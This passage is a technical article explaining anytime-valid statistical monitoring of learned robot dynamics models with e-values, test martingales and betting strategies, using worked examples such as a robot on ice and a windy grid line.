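# Anytime-valid monitoring of dynamics models with test martingales and conformal methods

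## Checking a learned dynamics model while it runs

A dynamics model predicts the next state of a system from the system's history and the action a controller takes. Robots and other automated systems use such models to plan, by simulating where each candidate action would lead and picking one with a good outcome. Engineers often learn the model from recorded data instead of deriving it from physics. A learned model can stop fitting when the world changes, so runtime monitoring checks during operation whether it still fits. Anytime-valid monitoring is a statistical form of runtime monitoring that lets an operator inspect the evidence after every step, and stop at any moment, while the chance of a false alarm stays below a limit the operator sets in advance.

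### A robot on ice

Ward, Etter and colleagues (2025), in *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time*, ran a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, on grass, mulch, pavement and an ice rink. The robot's state consists of its position, orientation, velocity and turning rate, which it estimates from on-board sensors (odometry). Its actions are commanded forward and turning speeds. Each 0.1-second step yields one transition, consisting of the current state, the action taken and the next state observed. In each planning round, the robot used the model to simulate 100 candidate action sequences, each 2.5 seconds long, and predict where each would end.

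Suppose the robot drives at one metre per second and the model predicts that it will advance 10 cm in the next step. If odometry measures 9.6 cm, the prediction error is 0.4 cm. On ice the wheels slip, and the same command might move the robot only 7 cm, an error of 3 cm. Repeated over a simulated sequence of 25 steps, that error would leave the model's predicted position 75 cm from where the robot would really be.

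In Ward and colleagues' simulator, a fixed model accumulated large errors on ice, and a planner whose model adapted too slowly hit obstacles after the ground changed from pavement to ice. On the real rink, however, the planner kept control of the robot despite the errors of the poorer models. So a wrong model can cause a collision but isn't always harmful. Ward and colleagues refit the model continuously, which took about five seconds of data on unfamiliar ice. A monitor only tests whether the model in use still fits.

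Monitoring a model matters more when a formal guarantee depends on it. Formal verification can use the model to compute the probability that a controller satisfies a specification, such as never entering a forbidden area. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Monitoring* that this probability applies to the real system only if the model matches that system.

Learned safety filters, which override dangerous actions, have the same weakness. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The existing filters they tested reacted too weakly, and the car collided. One filter used disagreement among an ensemble of predictors as its warning sign, but the disagreement stayed low, presumably because every predictor had learned the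 same outdated dynamics. The gap between predicted and observed states did rise when the car entered the zone. This is one case study with an artificial shift, but it is a good reason to compare predictions with observations rather than rely on a model's own uncertainty estimate.

A dynamics model's prediction can also be checked quickly, because the next state arrives a tenth of a second later. A hospital that deploys an image classifier, by contrast, may wait weeks for the biopsy that shows whether a diagnosis was right. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the monitor gets the observed states without extra data collection. However, an "observed" state is itself a measurement, and odometry has errors. In Cao and Bansal's system, an encoder infers the current state from both the camera image and the model's prediction, so the reference is not wholly independent of the prediction it is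 used to check.

### The vocabulary of a test

A statistical monitor checks for evidence against a statement called the null hypothesis, and raises an alarm when it rejects that statement. A simple null hypothesis is that on every step, whatever has happened before, the robot is as likely to land left of its predicted position as right of it. A false alarm is an alarm raised when the null hypothesis is true. Detection power is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is false.

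Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, give numbers for the equivalent problem with a coin. The best test of fixed size needs 280 tosses to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with about a 5% chance of either kind of mistake. It rejects fairness at 154 heads or more. For the robot, 280 tosses correspond to 28 seconds of driving. The test has much less power against smaller departures, and if the true figure is 55%, it detects the bias only about half the time.

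*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) defines "the information available so far" for a controlled system as everything known once the controller has chosen its action and before the next state appears. A monitor must fix its prediction and the weight it will give the next observation before that observation arrives. Otherwise, it could choose the weight after seeing the data and make a correct model look bad. This information includes the action because controllers react to what happens. If large errors make the robot brake, later errors depend on earlier ones, and a test that assumes independent observations no longer applies.

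A stopping time is a rule that determines at each moment, from the information available so far, whether to stop. "Stop at the third error above 2 cm" qualifies, but "stop one second before the first skid" does not, because applying it requires seeing the future. The moment of an alarm is also a stopping time, which allows a strict definition of a valid monitor. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) call a monitor valid at level α if the probability that it ever raises a false alarm, over a run of any length, is at most α. This bound must hold even when the environment's behaviour depends on its whole past and varies with time.

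### Why an ordinary test fails under repeated inspection

The 280-step test is valid for only one look at the data, at step 280. For a robot that takes ten actions a second, that means waiting 28 seconds, which few operators would accept. The obvious shortcut is to compute a p-value (the probability, under the null hypothesis, of data at least as extreme as those observed) after every step and raise an alarm the first time it falls below 0.05.

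When the null hypothesis is true, a test at any single step gives a p-value below 0.05 only 5% of the time, but the probability that this happens at least once grows with every look at the data. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this growth in 1969, and the chapter *Sequential Analysis* reports their figures for 5, 100 and 1,000 equally spaced looks. The remaining values come from SISCER's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), lecture notes from a University of Washington course on clinical trials. The last column below converts looks into driving time for a robot that tests after every step.

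| Looks at the data | Probability of at least one false alarm | Driving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.1 s |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 14.2% | 0.5 s |
| 10 | 19.3% | 1 s |
| 20 | 24.8% | 2 s |
| 100 | 37.4% | 10 s |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | 100 s |
| Unlimited | 100% | unlimited |

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes a new simulation that supports the old figures. Across 20,000 experiments with 100 looks each, the false-positive rate was 37.6%, with a standard error of about a third of a percentage point. The exact rate depends on the number and spacing of the looks, but under this rule a robot with a perfectly good model would have a better than even chance of a false alarm within two minutes.

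The percentages in the last row of the table climb more slowly than they would for separate experiments, because each look reuses the data from earlier looks. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time, against 25% here. In the standard case, the test statistic is a z-score, the accumulated error divided by its standard deviation, and the test rejects when the z-score leaves the range from −1.96 to 1.96. The z-scores after *s* and *t* observations, where *s* is the smaller number, have a correlation of √(*s*/*t*) (derived in the SISCER notes). After 100 and 101 steps the correlation is 0.995, so the second look adds almost nothing to the chance of a false alarm. After 10 and 10,000 steps it is 0.03, so the two looks are nearly independent and together produce a false alarm about 9.75% of the time.

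If the pattern continues with looks at step 10, step 10,000, step 10,000,000 and so on, the probability of no false alarm after *m* looks is roughly 0.95 to the power *m*, which shrinks towards zero. A monitor that tests after every step makes all of these looks and the ones in between, so its false alarm rate also climbs towards 100%. The rate climbs slowly between 100 and 1,000 looks because each new look in the pattern requires a much longer run than the last. Ramdas and Wang cite the traditional name for the practice, "sampling to a foregone conclusion", and *Always Valid Inference* (2015) warns people who run online A/B experiments about the same 100% error rate.

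Medical statisticians dealt with this problem long before roboticists did, by using a stricter threshold. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes his finding that, in a scenario with ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each look holds the overall false-positive rate at 5%. This works if the investigators know in advance that there will be ten looks. Later "alpha-spending" methods allocate the 5% gradually over a trial, which allows a more flexible schedule, but they still need a planned total amount of data, and the decision to look must not depend on what the data have shown. Robot monitoring meets neither condition, because a robot has no planned last step and its operators look at the monitor when something seems wrong.

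Anytime-valid monitors replace the p-value with a running total of evidence. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that this total ever reaches the alarm threshold is at most α. Sequential tests are sometimes slower to detect a problem than fixed-sample tests, but they can also be faster. In Ramdas and Wang's simulations of the coin problem, Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s needed 139 tosses on average when the coin was biased, about half the 280 that the fixed test requires, with similar error rates.

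### Which hypothesis to test

The natural null hypothesis, that the learned model is exactly right, is a poor choice because it is almost certainly false. Suppose engineers estimate from 400 recorded moves that a robot's command succeeds with probability 0.75. The standard error is about two percentage points, so the true value could easily be 0.77. An ordinary test designed to detect a difference of this size needs about 6,000 transitions for 95% power, which the robot collects in about ten minutes. The resulting alarm would be correct but useless, since hardly any planner would behave differently at 0.77. Kurečka and colleagues conclude that monitoring a single learned model is uninformative because everyone is nearly certain in advance that it should raise an alarm.

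That verdict may be a little harsh. Small errors go undetected on a short run, so an early alarm does point to a large mismatch. But over a long deployment, the alarm alone does not show whether it was caused by ice or by an estimate that was always two points off. Henzinger and colleagues also assume that every model is wrong, but they report a running interval for the model's average prediction score instead of a verdict.

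Monitors that do give a verdict test one or more of four other hypotheses, either instead of exact correctness or alongside it. Running several tests at once requires dividing the allowed false-alarm probability among them. For example, running four tests at 1.25% each keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. Each of the four tests can miss some kinds of model error.

Kurečka and colleagues test whether the true next-state probabilities lie within stated bounds. In their running example, an agent on a line of cells reaches the intended cell with probability 0.75, and the model widens this to a range from 0.65 to 0.85. A wind that shifts 0.2 of probability to the right raises the success probability of moves to the right to 0.95 and lowers that of moves to the left to 0.55, both outside the range. A wind a quarter as strong gives 0.80 and 0.70, both inside the range, so any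 alarm would be false. Over 100 moves, however, this weaker wind carries the agent about ten cells further right than the original model predicts.

A simpler hypothesis is that the prediction error exceeds a tolerance, say 2 cm, on at most 5% of steps. Testing it won't reveal small errors that all point the same way. If a robot lands 1.5 cm too far left on every step, the error never exceeds the tolerance, but a 25-step simulation of its path ends nearly 40 cm off. Trakas and colleagues reverse the hypothesis. Their robot begins with a cautious safety margin that is known to suffice, and the null hypothesis for each smaller margin is that prediction shortfalls exceed it too often. Rejecting the null certifies the smaller margin, so a mistaken rejection wrongly certifies a margin as safe, which is much worse than a false alarm.

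If nobody can state bounds or a tolerance, a monitor can test whether the prediction errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the sequence is equally probable. A robot that drives from pavement onto ice breaks exchangeability because the large errors come at the end. A monitor that compares errors only with earlier errors from the same run can't detect a model that is equally bad throughout, as may happen when the robot starts on ice and stays there.

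Finally, the hypothesis can concern a limit on a safety-relevant quantity. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor a learned function of the state whose expected value must not rise from one step to the next. If that condition holds everywhere, the function's starting value is an upper bound on the probability that the system ever leaves its safe region. An alarm means that the data no longer support the condition, but Cao and colleagues note that it does not predict a crash. Such a monitor does not detect changes that do not affect the safety quantity. If thick grass slows the robot by 40% in an open field, every predicted position is wrong and the robot arrives late, but with no obstacle nearby the safety function may never rise.

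## E-values and test martingales

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. If several distributions satisfy the null, this bound must hold under each of them. Large e-values are evidence against the null because an e-value is unlikely to be large when the null is true. By Markov's inequality, the probability under the null that it reaches 20 is at most 1/20.

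The robot in the earlier example advanced 9.6 cm when its model predicted 10 cm. If the model's predictive standard deviation is 0.8 cm, the standardised error is the 0.4 cm shortfall divided by 0.8 cm, or 0.5. While the model is right, standardised errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. On wet ground the robot falls short by 0.4 cm on average, so the mean rises to 0.5 while the variance stays at 1.

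The likelihood ratio of an error *x* is its probability density on wet ground divided by its density under the model, which equals exp(0.5*x* − 0.125). This ratio is an e-value because its expected value under the model is 1. The expected value of exp(0.5*x*) is exp(0.125), and the factor exp(−0.125) cancels it. An error of 2 gives an e-value of 2.40, an error of 0 gives 0.88 and an error of −1 gives 0.54. The e-value is above 1 when the error is above 0.25, the midpoint between the two means.

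### How e-values differ from p-values and Bayes factors

Under the null, a p-value has probability at most α of being α or less, for every α between 0 and 1. An error of 2 has a one-sided p-value of 0.023, whose reciprocal is 44, far above the e-value of 2.40. Ramdas and Wang explain the gap in terms of betting. A bet that pays 44 for errors of 2 or more, and nothing otherwise, is fair if the gambler picks it in advance. Taking the reciprocal of a p-value amounts to picking the most profitable such bet after seeing the error. The reciprocal of an e-value is always a valid p-value, but the reciprocal of a p-value is generally not an e-value. If a p-value is uniform under the null, its reciprocal has infinite expected value.

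A p-value also depends on when the investigator would have stopped. Ramdas and Wang give the example of eight coin tosses with seven heads, ending in a run of five heads. If the plan was to toss eight times, the p-value for a fair coin is 0.035. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, it is 0.078. The likelihood ratio of an 80% chance of heads to a fair coin is 10.7 under either plan.

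A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the alternative divided by their probability under the null, each averaged over its own prior. It is an e-value when the null is a single distribution. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) point out in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that when the null contains several distributions, the Bayes factor's expected value under the null is 1 only on average over the null's prior.

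Suppose the null is that a robot's moves succeed with probability 0.65 throughout or 0.85 throughout, with equal prior weight, and the alternative is 0.95. One successful move gives a Bayes factor of 0.95/0.75 = 1.27, and one failure gives 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. If the true probability is 0.85, the expected Bayes factor after one move is 1.11, which exceeds the limit of 1 for an e-value. Over many moves it rises towards 2, and a threshold of 20 then guarantees a false alarm probability of at most 10%, rather than 5%.

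### Betting one step at a time

To see how evidence accumulates over many steps, imagine a gambler who doubts the model and starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step, the gambler chooses a payoff for every possible next state. These payoffs must together form an e-value given the past, which means that under the null hypothesis, each unit staked returns at most one unit on average. After the robot moves, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by the payoff for the state that occurred.

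With the likelihood-ratio bet, standardised errors of 0.8, −0.3, 1.4 and 0.6 give payoffs of 1.32, 0.76, 1.78 and 1.19. Wealth starts at 1 and moves to 1.32, 1.00, 1.78 and 2.12.

A test martingale is a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and whose expected next value, given the information so far, equals its current value under every distribution in the null. A test supermartingale may also fall in expectation. The gambler's wealth is a test supermartingale. Current wealth is already known when the next payoff arrives, so the expected new wealth is the current wealth times the expected payoff, and the expected payoff is at most 1 under the null.

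The bet on wet ground gives a test martingale for the null that the mean error is exactly 0. It gives a test supermartingale for the wider null that the mean error on each step is at most 0. For instance, if the true mean is −0.2, expected wealth falls by about 10% per step. Ramdas and Wang show that no other bet against this wider null makes wealth grow faster when the mean is 0.5, so widening the null does not slow growth in that case.

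The errors need not be independent, because both the model's next prediction and the gambler's next bet can take past errors into account. However, each payoff must be fair given the past, not just an e-value on its own. For example, using the same error twice would square the payoff, and the squared payoff has an expected value of 1.28 under the model.

The gambler can also change strategy midway. If the wealth is 6 when the robot shuts down on Monday, engineers can study Monday's data, design new bets, and start Tuesday from 6. The product of the two days' results remains valid as long as they don't discard Monday's result when it is unfavourable.

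### Ville's inequality

By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that a test supermartingale ever reaches 1/α under the null hypothesis is at most α. The monitor therefore raises an alarm when wealth first reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

The proof takes a few lines. Choose any number of steps *n*, and let the gambler stop betting when wealth first reaches 1/α, or at step *n* if that has not happened. Stopping means replacing all later bets with one that always pays 1, which is fair, so the expected final wealth is still at most 1. Final wealth is at least 1/α in every run that reached the threshold, and at least 0 in every other run. Hence

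1 ≥ expected final wealth ≥ (1/α) × P(wealth reaches 1/α by step *n*),

and the probability is at most α. The bound is the same for every *n*, so it also holds for a run with no end.

The true false-alarm rate is usually a little below α, because wealth tends to jump over the threshold instead of landing on it. In Ramdas and Wang's coin simulation, a threshold of 20 gave false alarms in 4% of runs, although their test also stopped without an alarm whenever wealth fell to 0.05.

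The inequality also applies from any point in a run. If the model is right and wealth stands at 5, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most one quarter. An operator may also report the highest wealth so far, but only as a p-value. If wealth peaked at 12 and has since fallen to 2, 1/12 is a valid p-value, but the current e-value is 2.

### Growth rate

When the model is wrong, how quickly the alarm comes depends on the growth rate, which is the expected increase in log-wealth per step. Because payoffs multiply, their logarithms add. On wet ground the average error is 0.5, so the growth rate is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.125. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so wealth reaches 20 after about 3 / 0.125 = 24 steps, or 2.4 seconds of driving. This assumes that the ground is wet from the start of betting. If it became wet later, wealth lost before the change would delay the alarm.

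If the model is right, the error averages 0 and log-wealth falls by an average of 0.125 per step, so typical wealth after 24 steps is about 0.05. Expected wealth is still exactly 1, because rare runs with very high wealth offset the many with low wealth.

Polson and colleagues prove that the average time to the alarm is the logarithm of the threshold divided by the growth rate, plus a correction that grows at most like the square root of that logarithm. Their result requires extreme log-payoffs to be rare, as they are when the errors are normal. In the running example, the jump over the threshold adds two or three steps to the average. Individual runs vary much more than that. An approximate calculation suggests about 15% raise the alarm within ten steps and about 10% take more than fifty.

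No bet grows faster than the likelihood ratio between the true distribution and the model. The ratio's growth rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a shift of size *d* in a normal mean, this is *d*²/2, so halving the shift quadruples the detection time. A shift of 0.25 would take about 96 steps to detect even with the best bet.

A gambler who expects the wrong shift does worse. The table shows what happens when the true shift is 0.5 and the gambler uses the likelihood-ratio bet for some other shift.

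| Shift the gambler expects | Expected payoff | Growth rate per step | Steps to wealth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.045 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.094 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.125 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 1.45 | 0.094 | 32 |
| 1.0 | 1.65 | 0 | no upward trend |
| 1.2 | 1.82 | −0.12 | wealth shrinks |

The expected payoff rises down the table, but growth peaks at the true shift and then turns negative. In the last row, the gambler makes an average profit of 82% per step, but a few huge payoffs account for that average, and the ordinary payoffs shrink the gambler's wealth towards zero.

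Staking everything on a single outcome is even worse. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the error exceeds 2 cm with probability at most 5% on each step, given the past. A bet that pays 20 times the stake when the error exceeds 2 cm, and nothing otherwise, is fair under this null. If the true rate is 10%, the expected payoff is twice the stake, but the gambler has a 90% chance of losing everything on the first step, and wealth then stays at zero regardless of later outcomes.

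The remedy is to stake a fraction of wealth and keep the rest. Staking 5.3% gives the best growth rate, about 0.021 per step. Staking 20% still multiplies expected wealth by 1.2 per step, but in the long run wealth shrinks by about 4% per step. Ramdas and Wang describe an adaptive rule that stakes whichever fraction would have grown fastest on past payoffs. If the payoffs are independent draws from one distribution with a mean above 1, and the logarithm of the payoff has a finite mean, wealth under this rule grows without limit.

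Growth rate is the sensible criterion for monitoring a robot because nobody knows in advance which step will matter, but it doesn't suit every test. The 280-toss coin test is an all-or-nothing bet, with an e-value of 20 if it rejects fairness and 0 otherwise. Its growth rate is minus infinity, yet no test with the same false-alarm rate has more power at exactly 280 tosses.

### What wealth does not measure

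Ville's inequality limits false alarms but not missed changes. If the robot starts to overshoot its predictions, so that the mean error moves to −0.5, the bet on a shift of +0.5 loses 0.375 in log-wealth per step on average and will probably never raise an alarm. If the mean stays at 0 and the variance doubles, the same bet has an expected payoff of 1.13 per step but still loses 0.125 in log-wealth on average. Low wealth is therefore weak evidence that the model is right, because the bet may have been on the wrong alternative.

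The 5% limit also applies to each run separately. A company that operates 100 robots with correct models could see up to five false alarms on average.

The probability that the model is wrong depends on the prior odds, so a wealth of 20 does not by itself make it 95%. Suppose that one deployment in 100 starts on wet ground and the rest match the model. Wealth in the running example is a likelihood ratio, so Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 20. The resulting odds are about 1 to 5, or a 17% probability that the ground is wet. With even prior odds, the same wealth would give 95%. This conversion isn't available for bets that are not likelihood ratios.

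Polson and colleagues distinguish between whether a threshold is valid and whether it is a good choice. For a single choice between two hypotheses, they derive the threshold that minimises expected loss: the prior odds in favour of the null, multiplied by the loss from a false alarm relative to the loss from a missed change. In the wet-ground example, this threshold is 9.9 if a missed change is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and 99 if the two are equally bad. A threshold of 20 gives the 5% guarantee in both cases, but may stop the robot too late in the first and too often in the second.

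### Betting when the new dynamics are unknown

Engineers rarely know in advance how the dynamics will change. The simplest response is to divide the starting capital among several strategies and add up their wealth. An average of test martingales is also a test martingale, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. If we bet half the capital on a shift of +0.5 and half on −0.5, the winning half alone brings the total to 20 once it has grown 40-fold. That takes about 30 steps, compared with 24 if we had bet all the capital on the correct shift.

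With eight strategies, for shifts of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 in each direction, the strategy for the true shift has to multiply its capital by 160, which takes about 41 steps. This figure is pessimistic because the other strategies may also contribute. In general, mixing *K* strategies equally lowers log-wealth by at most ln *K* compared with the best single strategy, for any run length and any data.

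A continuous mixture covers every possible shift. If the gambler spreads the capital over shifts according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the average error over *t* steps is *m*, then log-wealth is

*t*²*m*²/(2(1 + *t*)) − ½ ln(1 + *t*).

When the errors average 0.5, this passes ln 20 after about 40 steps. Most of the loss from not knowing the shift comes from the second term, which grows only logarithmically with time, while the first term grows linearly. The spread of capital looks like a Bayesian prior, but it doesn't have to reflect anyone's beliefs. A poor choice slows detection but cannot raise the false-alarm rate above α.

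The alternative is a plug-in bet, in which the gambler estimates the shift from earlier errors and bets on the estimate. In the normal example, a wrong estimate reduces the growth rate by half its squared error. The average of *t* − 1 errors has variance 1/(*t* − 1), so the expected loss at step *t* is 1/(2(*t* − 1)). These losses add up to roughly ½ ln *t*, about the same as the loss from the continuous mixture. The expected loss is largest in the early steps. The second bet relies on a single error and loses 0.5 on average, which is four steps' worth of growth in the running example. Pulling the first few estimates towards a cautious guess reduces this loss.

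Ramdas and Wang compared these methods on 500 observations with a true shift of 0.3, averaging log-wealth over 1,000 runs. A gambler who knows the shift gains an average of 0.045 per step, or 22.5 in total. The average total is 12.5 for betting on 0.1 throughout, about 16.7 for drawing a random shift between 0 and 0.5 at each step, and about 19 for the plug-in bet. In the simulation, the plug-in bets and the mixture overtook the fixed and random bets, and their log-wealth eventually rose as steeply as that of the gambler who knew the shift. The mixture seems the better default for a safety monitor because its ln *K* limit holds in every run, whereas the plug-in calculation holds only on average.

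### Combining monitors

A robot may have separate monitors for position, heading, speed and turning rate. All four use the same odometry, so their e-values depend on one another in ways nobody has modelled. Their average is still an e-value, by the same argument as for mixtures.

The product of several e-values is valid only under further conditions, such as independence, though it can be much larger than their average. Four e-values of 3, for example, have a product of 81 and an average of 3. Ramdas and Wang prove that when the dependence between e-values is unknown, no valid symmetric rule for combining them can give a result that is both above 1 and larger than their plain average. Engineers who trust the position monitor most can give it more weight, as long as they fix the weights in advance.

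Averaging the four monitors raises an alarm no later than splitting the false-alarm probability among them. Splitting gives each test a level of 1.25% and a threshold of 80. If any one of them reaches 80, the average of the four is at least 20, which is enough for an alarm. The average also reaches 20 when two monitors are at 40, though neither would raise an alarm under splitting. If only one monitor detects the shift of 0.5 and the others contribute nothing, the averaged monitor takes about 35 steps to raise an alarm instead of 24.

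The drawback is that an alarm from the average rejects only the claim that all four null hypotheses hold. Separate tests at 1.25% each would also show which one failed. Averaging over time also requires each monitor's bets to be fair given everything the other monitors have recorded. This holds automatically if the null hypothesis is that the model's predicted distribution is correct given the full history.

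### When e-processes add nothing

A test supermartingale must never rise in expectation from one step to the next. An e-process satisfies a weaker condition. It is a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, under every distribution in the null. The proof of Ville's inequality uses only this condition, so the same alarm threshold works for e-processes. Polson and colleagues, however, reserve the word "e-process" for test supermartingales.

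A sequence of e-values is not always an e-process. If engineers reanalyse all the data after every step, each result may be a valid e-value for that step but not at a stopping time. Ramdas and Wang give a general method for turning such a sequence into an e-process. It assigns a weight to every future step, with weights that sum to 1, and adds up the weighted e-values so far. With suitable weights, this reduces the logarithm of the e-value at step *n* by about ln *n* + 2 ln ln *n*. At step 100 the reduction is 7.7, more than twice the log-wealth needed for an alarm at 5%, so the method suits long runs better than quick detection.

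In the betting picture, an e-process corresponds to a gambler who plays a separate game against each distribution in the null and reports the lowest wealth. Suppose the null is that every move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, given the past, and the gambler suspects 0.95. In the game against 0.85, a success multiplies wealth by 1.12 and a failure by 0.33. In the game against 0.65, the factors are 1.46 and 0.14. After one failed move, the lowest wealth is 0.14. If the true success probability is 0.85, the expected lowest wealth after the next move is 0.18. The lowest wealth can therefore rise in expectation under the null, so it is not a test supermartingale.

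It is an e-process because it never exceeds the wealth from the game against 0.85, which is a test supermartingale for the whole range. But this also means the gambler could have played only that game and always reported at least as much, so the extra generality did not help.

Clerico (2026), in *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses*, proves that the same thing happens for a large class of null hypotheses. Each null in this class states that, at every step and given the past, the averages of finitely many quantities lie in a fixed convex set, one that contains every point between any two of its members. An example is "the error exceeds 2 cm with probability at most 5%", where the quantity is 1 when the error exceeds 2 cm and 0 otherwise, and its average must lie between 0 and 0.05.

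For every e-process against such a null, there is a product of simple one-step bets that is at least as large at every step of every possible run. In the 2 cm example, each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(*y* − 0.05), where *y* is the quantity just described and the gambler uses past data to choose λ between 0 and 20. Setting λ to 20 gives the ruinous all-or-nothing bet, and smaller values stake only a fraction of the wealth.

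Any anytime-valid test at level α is equivalent to an e-process that equals 0 until the alarm and 1/α afterwards. Clerico's theorem therefore implies that, for any valid monitor of such a null, some betting monitor raises its alarm no later on every possible run. This reduces the search from all possible monitors to the choice of a few numbers per step. The theorem does not identify the best λ, which still depends on how the dynamics have changed.

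The search narrows further for the null that an error has probability at most 1/2 of being negative and at most 1/2 of being positive. Clerico shows that the gambler then need only bet on one side at each step, because equal stakes on both sides cancel when the error is nonzero and lose money when it is zero.

The theorem also covers any such step-by-step null about finitely many possible outcomes. Whether the result extends to nulls that impose infinitely many conditions is an open question. One such null is conditional sub-Gaussianity, which requires that the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The result is known to fail for exchangeability, which constrains the order of the whole sequence rather than each step given the past. As Clerico notes, earlier work showed that test supermartingales have no power against violations of exchangeability, while suitable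 e-processes do. A monitor that tests whether the order of the errors matters therefore cannot rely on a test supermartingale built from the full record of errors.

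## Testing predicted transition probabilities in finite-state models

A finite-state model has a fixed list of states and assigns a probability to each possible next state. The model is a Markov chain if these probabilities depend only on the current state, and a Markov decision process if they also depend on an agent's action. Betting against such a model is easy to set up because the gambler can list every possible next state in advance and attach a payoff to each.

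The windy line example from Kurečka and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. As before, the model assigns every move a success probability of 0.75. In the wind, moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55. A failed move, or slip, takes the agent one cell in the opposite direction.

### Betting on each transition

Suppose first that the model specifies one exact distribution *p* for the next state. The gambler chooses an alternative distribution *q* and sets the payoff for each state *x* to *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). This likelihood-ratio bet is fair for every choice of *q*, because *p*(*x*) cancels in the expected payoff under the model, leaving the sum of the *q*(*x*), which is 1.

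This calculation involves only the current step, so the real system need not be a Markov chain, its behaviour may vary with time, and the agent may change its policy at any point. The null hypothesis is only that, after each history, the next state follows the predicted distribution. Exchangeability would be an unrealistic assumption here, because the agent's successive positions depend strongly on one another even when the model is perfect.

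The gambler still needs a good *q*. Fields, Javidi and Shekhar (2025), in *Sequential One-Sided Hypothesis Testing of Markov Chains*, estimate it from the transitions seen so far, updating it after every step. Their false-alarm guarantee holds for any estimator, but their bound on detection time requires the real system to be an ergodic Markov chain, meaning that it can reach every state from every other and settles into stable visiting frequencies. The real probability of each transition must also be at most a fixed multiple of the model's, and the wealth lost to learning must grow only logarithmically. The expected time to the alarm is then roughly ln(1/α)/*D* for small α, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions, averaged over states according to how often the system visits them.

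Having to learn the transition probabilities reduces the test's evidence separately in each state. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives a formula for a two-state chain. It is equivalent to estimating each transition probability as (n + ½)/(N + 1), where n is the number of times the transition has occurred and N is the number of past visits to the state it starts from. Suppose a wheel either grips or slips at each step, and the model predicts a slip with probability 0.1 after a grip and 0.5 after a slip. In 18 transitions, the wheel slips after 4 of 10 grips and after 4 of 8 slips.

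The ten transitions from the gripping state multiply the gambler's wealth by 5.5. The eight from the slipping state match the model exactly, but they multiply wealth by 0.27 because the gambler was betting on imperfect estimates, so wealth ends at 1.5. For a chain with *m* states, Fields and colleagues use a worst-case bound of order ½*m*(*m* − 1) ln *t* on the log-wealth lost to learning after *t* steps. With five states and 1,000 steps, the bound is roughly 50 to 70, while an alarm at the 5% level requires a log-wealth of only 3.

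Fields and colleagues compared their sequential test with a fixed-length test on random five-state chains, with 500 trials per setting. The fixed-length test needed well over 10,000 observations to be sure of detecting the hardest changes. It needed the same number for easy changes, because nobody knows in advance which kind will occur. The sequential test stopped much earlier on easy changes. The researchers present this as a demonstration of adaptivity rather than a contest between the methods, which seems right because the fixed-length test solves a somewhat different problem.

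### Interval models and the fairness condition

A model with exact transition probabilities is almost certainly wrong, so a useful monitor tests a robust model, which assigns a set of admissible next-state distributions to each history. In an interval model, this uncertainty set contains every distribution that keeps the probability of each next state between a lower and an upper bound. On the line, the interval model allows a success probability between 0.65 and 0.85. The theory also covers any polytope, which is the set of all mixtures of finitely many distributions. The null holds as long as the true next-state distribution is in the uncertainty set at every step, even if it changes from step to step.

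A bet is fair against a robust model if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution in the set. Expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities, so the gambler only has to check the corners of the set. Kurečka and colleagues give the example of a move to the right with a payoff of 1.1 for success and 0.4 for a slip. This bet is fair because its expected payoff is below 1 at both corners: 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995 at a success probability of 0.85, and 0.855 at 0.65.

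In the wind, moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95, so the growth rate is 0.95 ln 1.1 + 0.05 ln 0.4, or about 0.045. At that rate, an agent that always moves right would trigger an alarm after about 67 steps.

The best fair bet on a move to the right multiplies wealth by 0.95/0.85 = 1.12 after a success and by 0.05/0.15 = 0.33 after a slip, and takes about 59 steps. The best bet against the exact model, with its single probability of 0.75, would take about 21. Tolerating ten percentage points of error in each direction adds the other 38 steps. Moves to the left are less informative. The best bet on them multiplies wealth by 0.85 after a success and by 1.29 after a slip, and takes about 141 steps.

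The 5% limit also depends on where the bounds come from. Suppose engineers compute them from recorded data, with a method that captures all the true probabilities at once in 99% of data sets. The chance of a false alarm in an unchanged system is then at most 6%, the original 5% plus the 1% chance that the bounds are wrong. If a transition occurs that the model gave probability zero, the monitor raises an alarm immediately. This is logically correct, but a model learned from sparse data may contain many zeros only because those transitions were missing from the data.

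### Turning a guess into a fair bet

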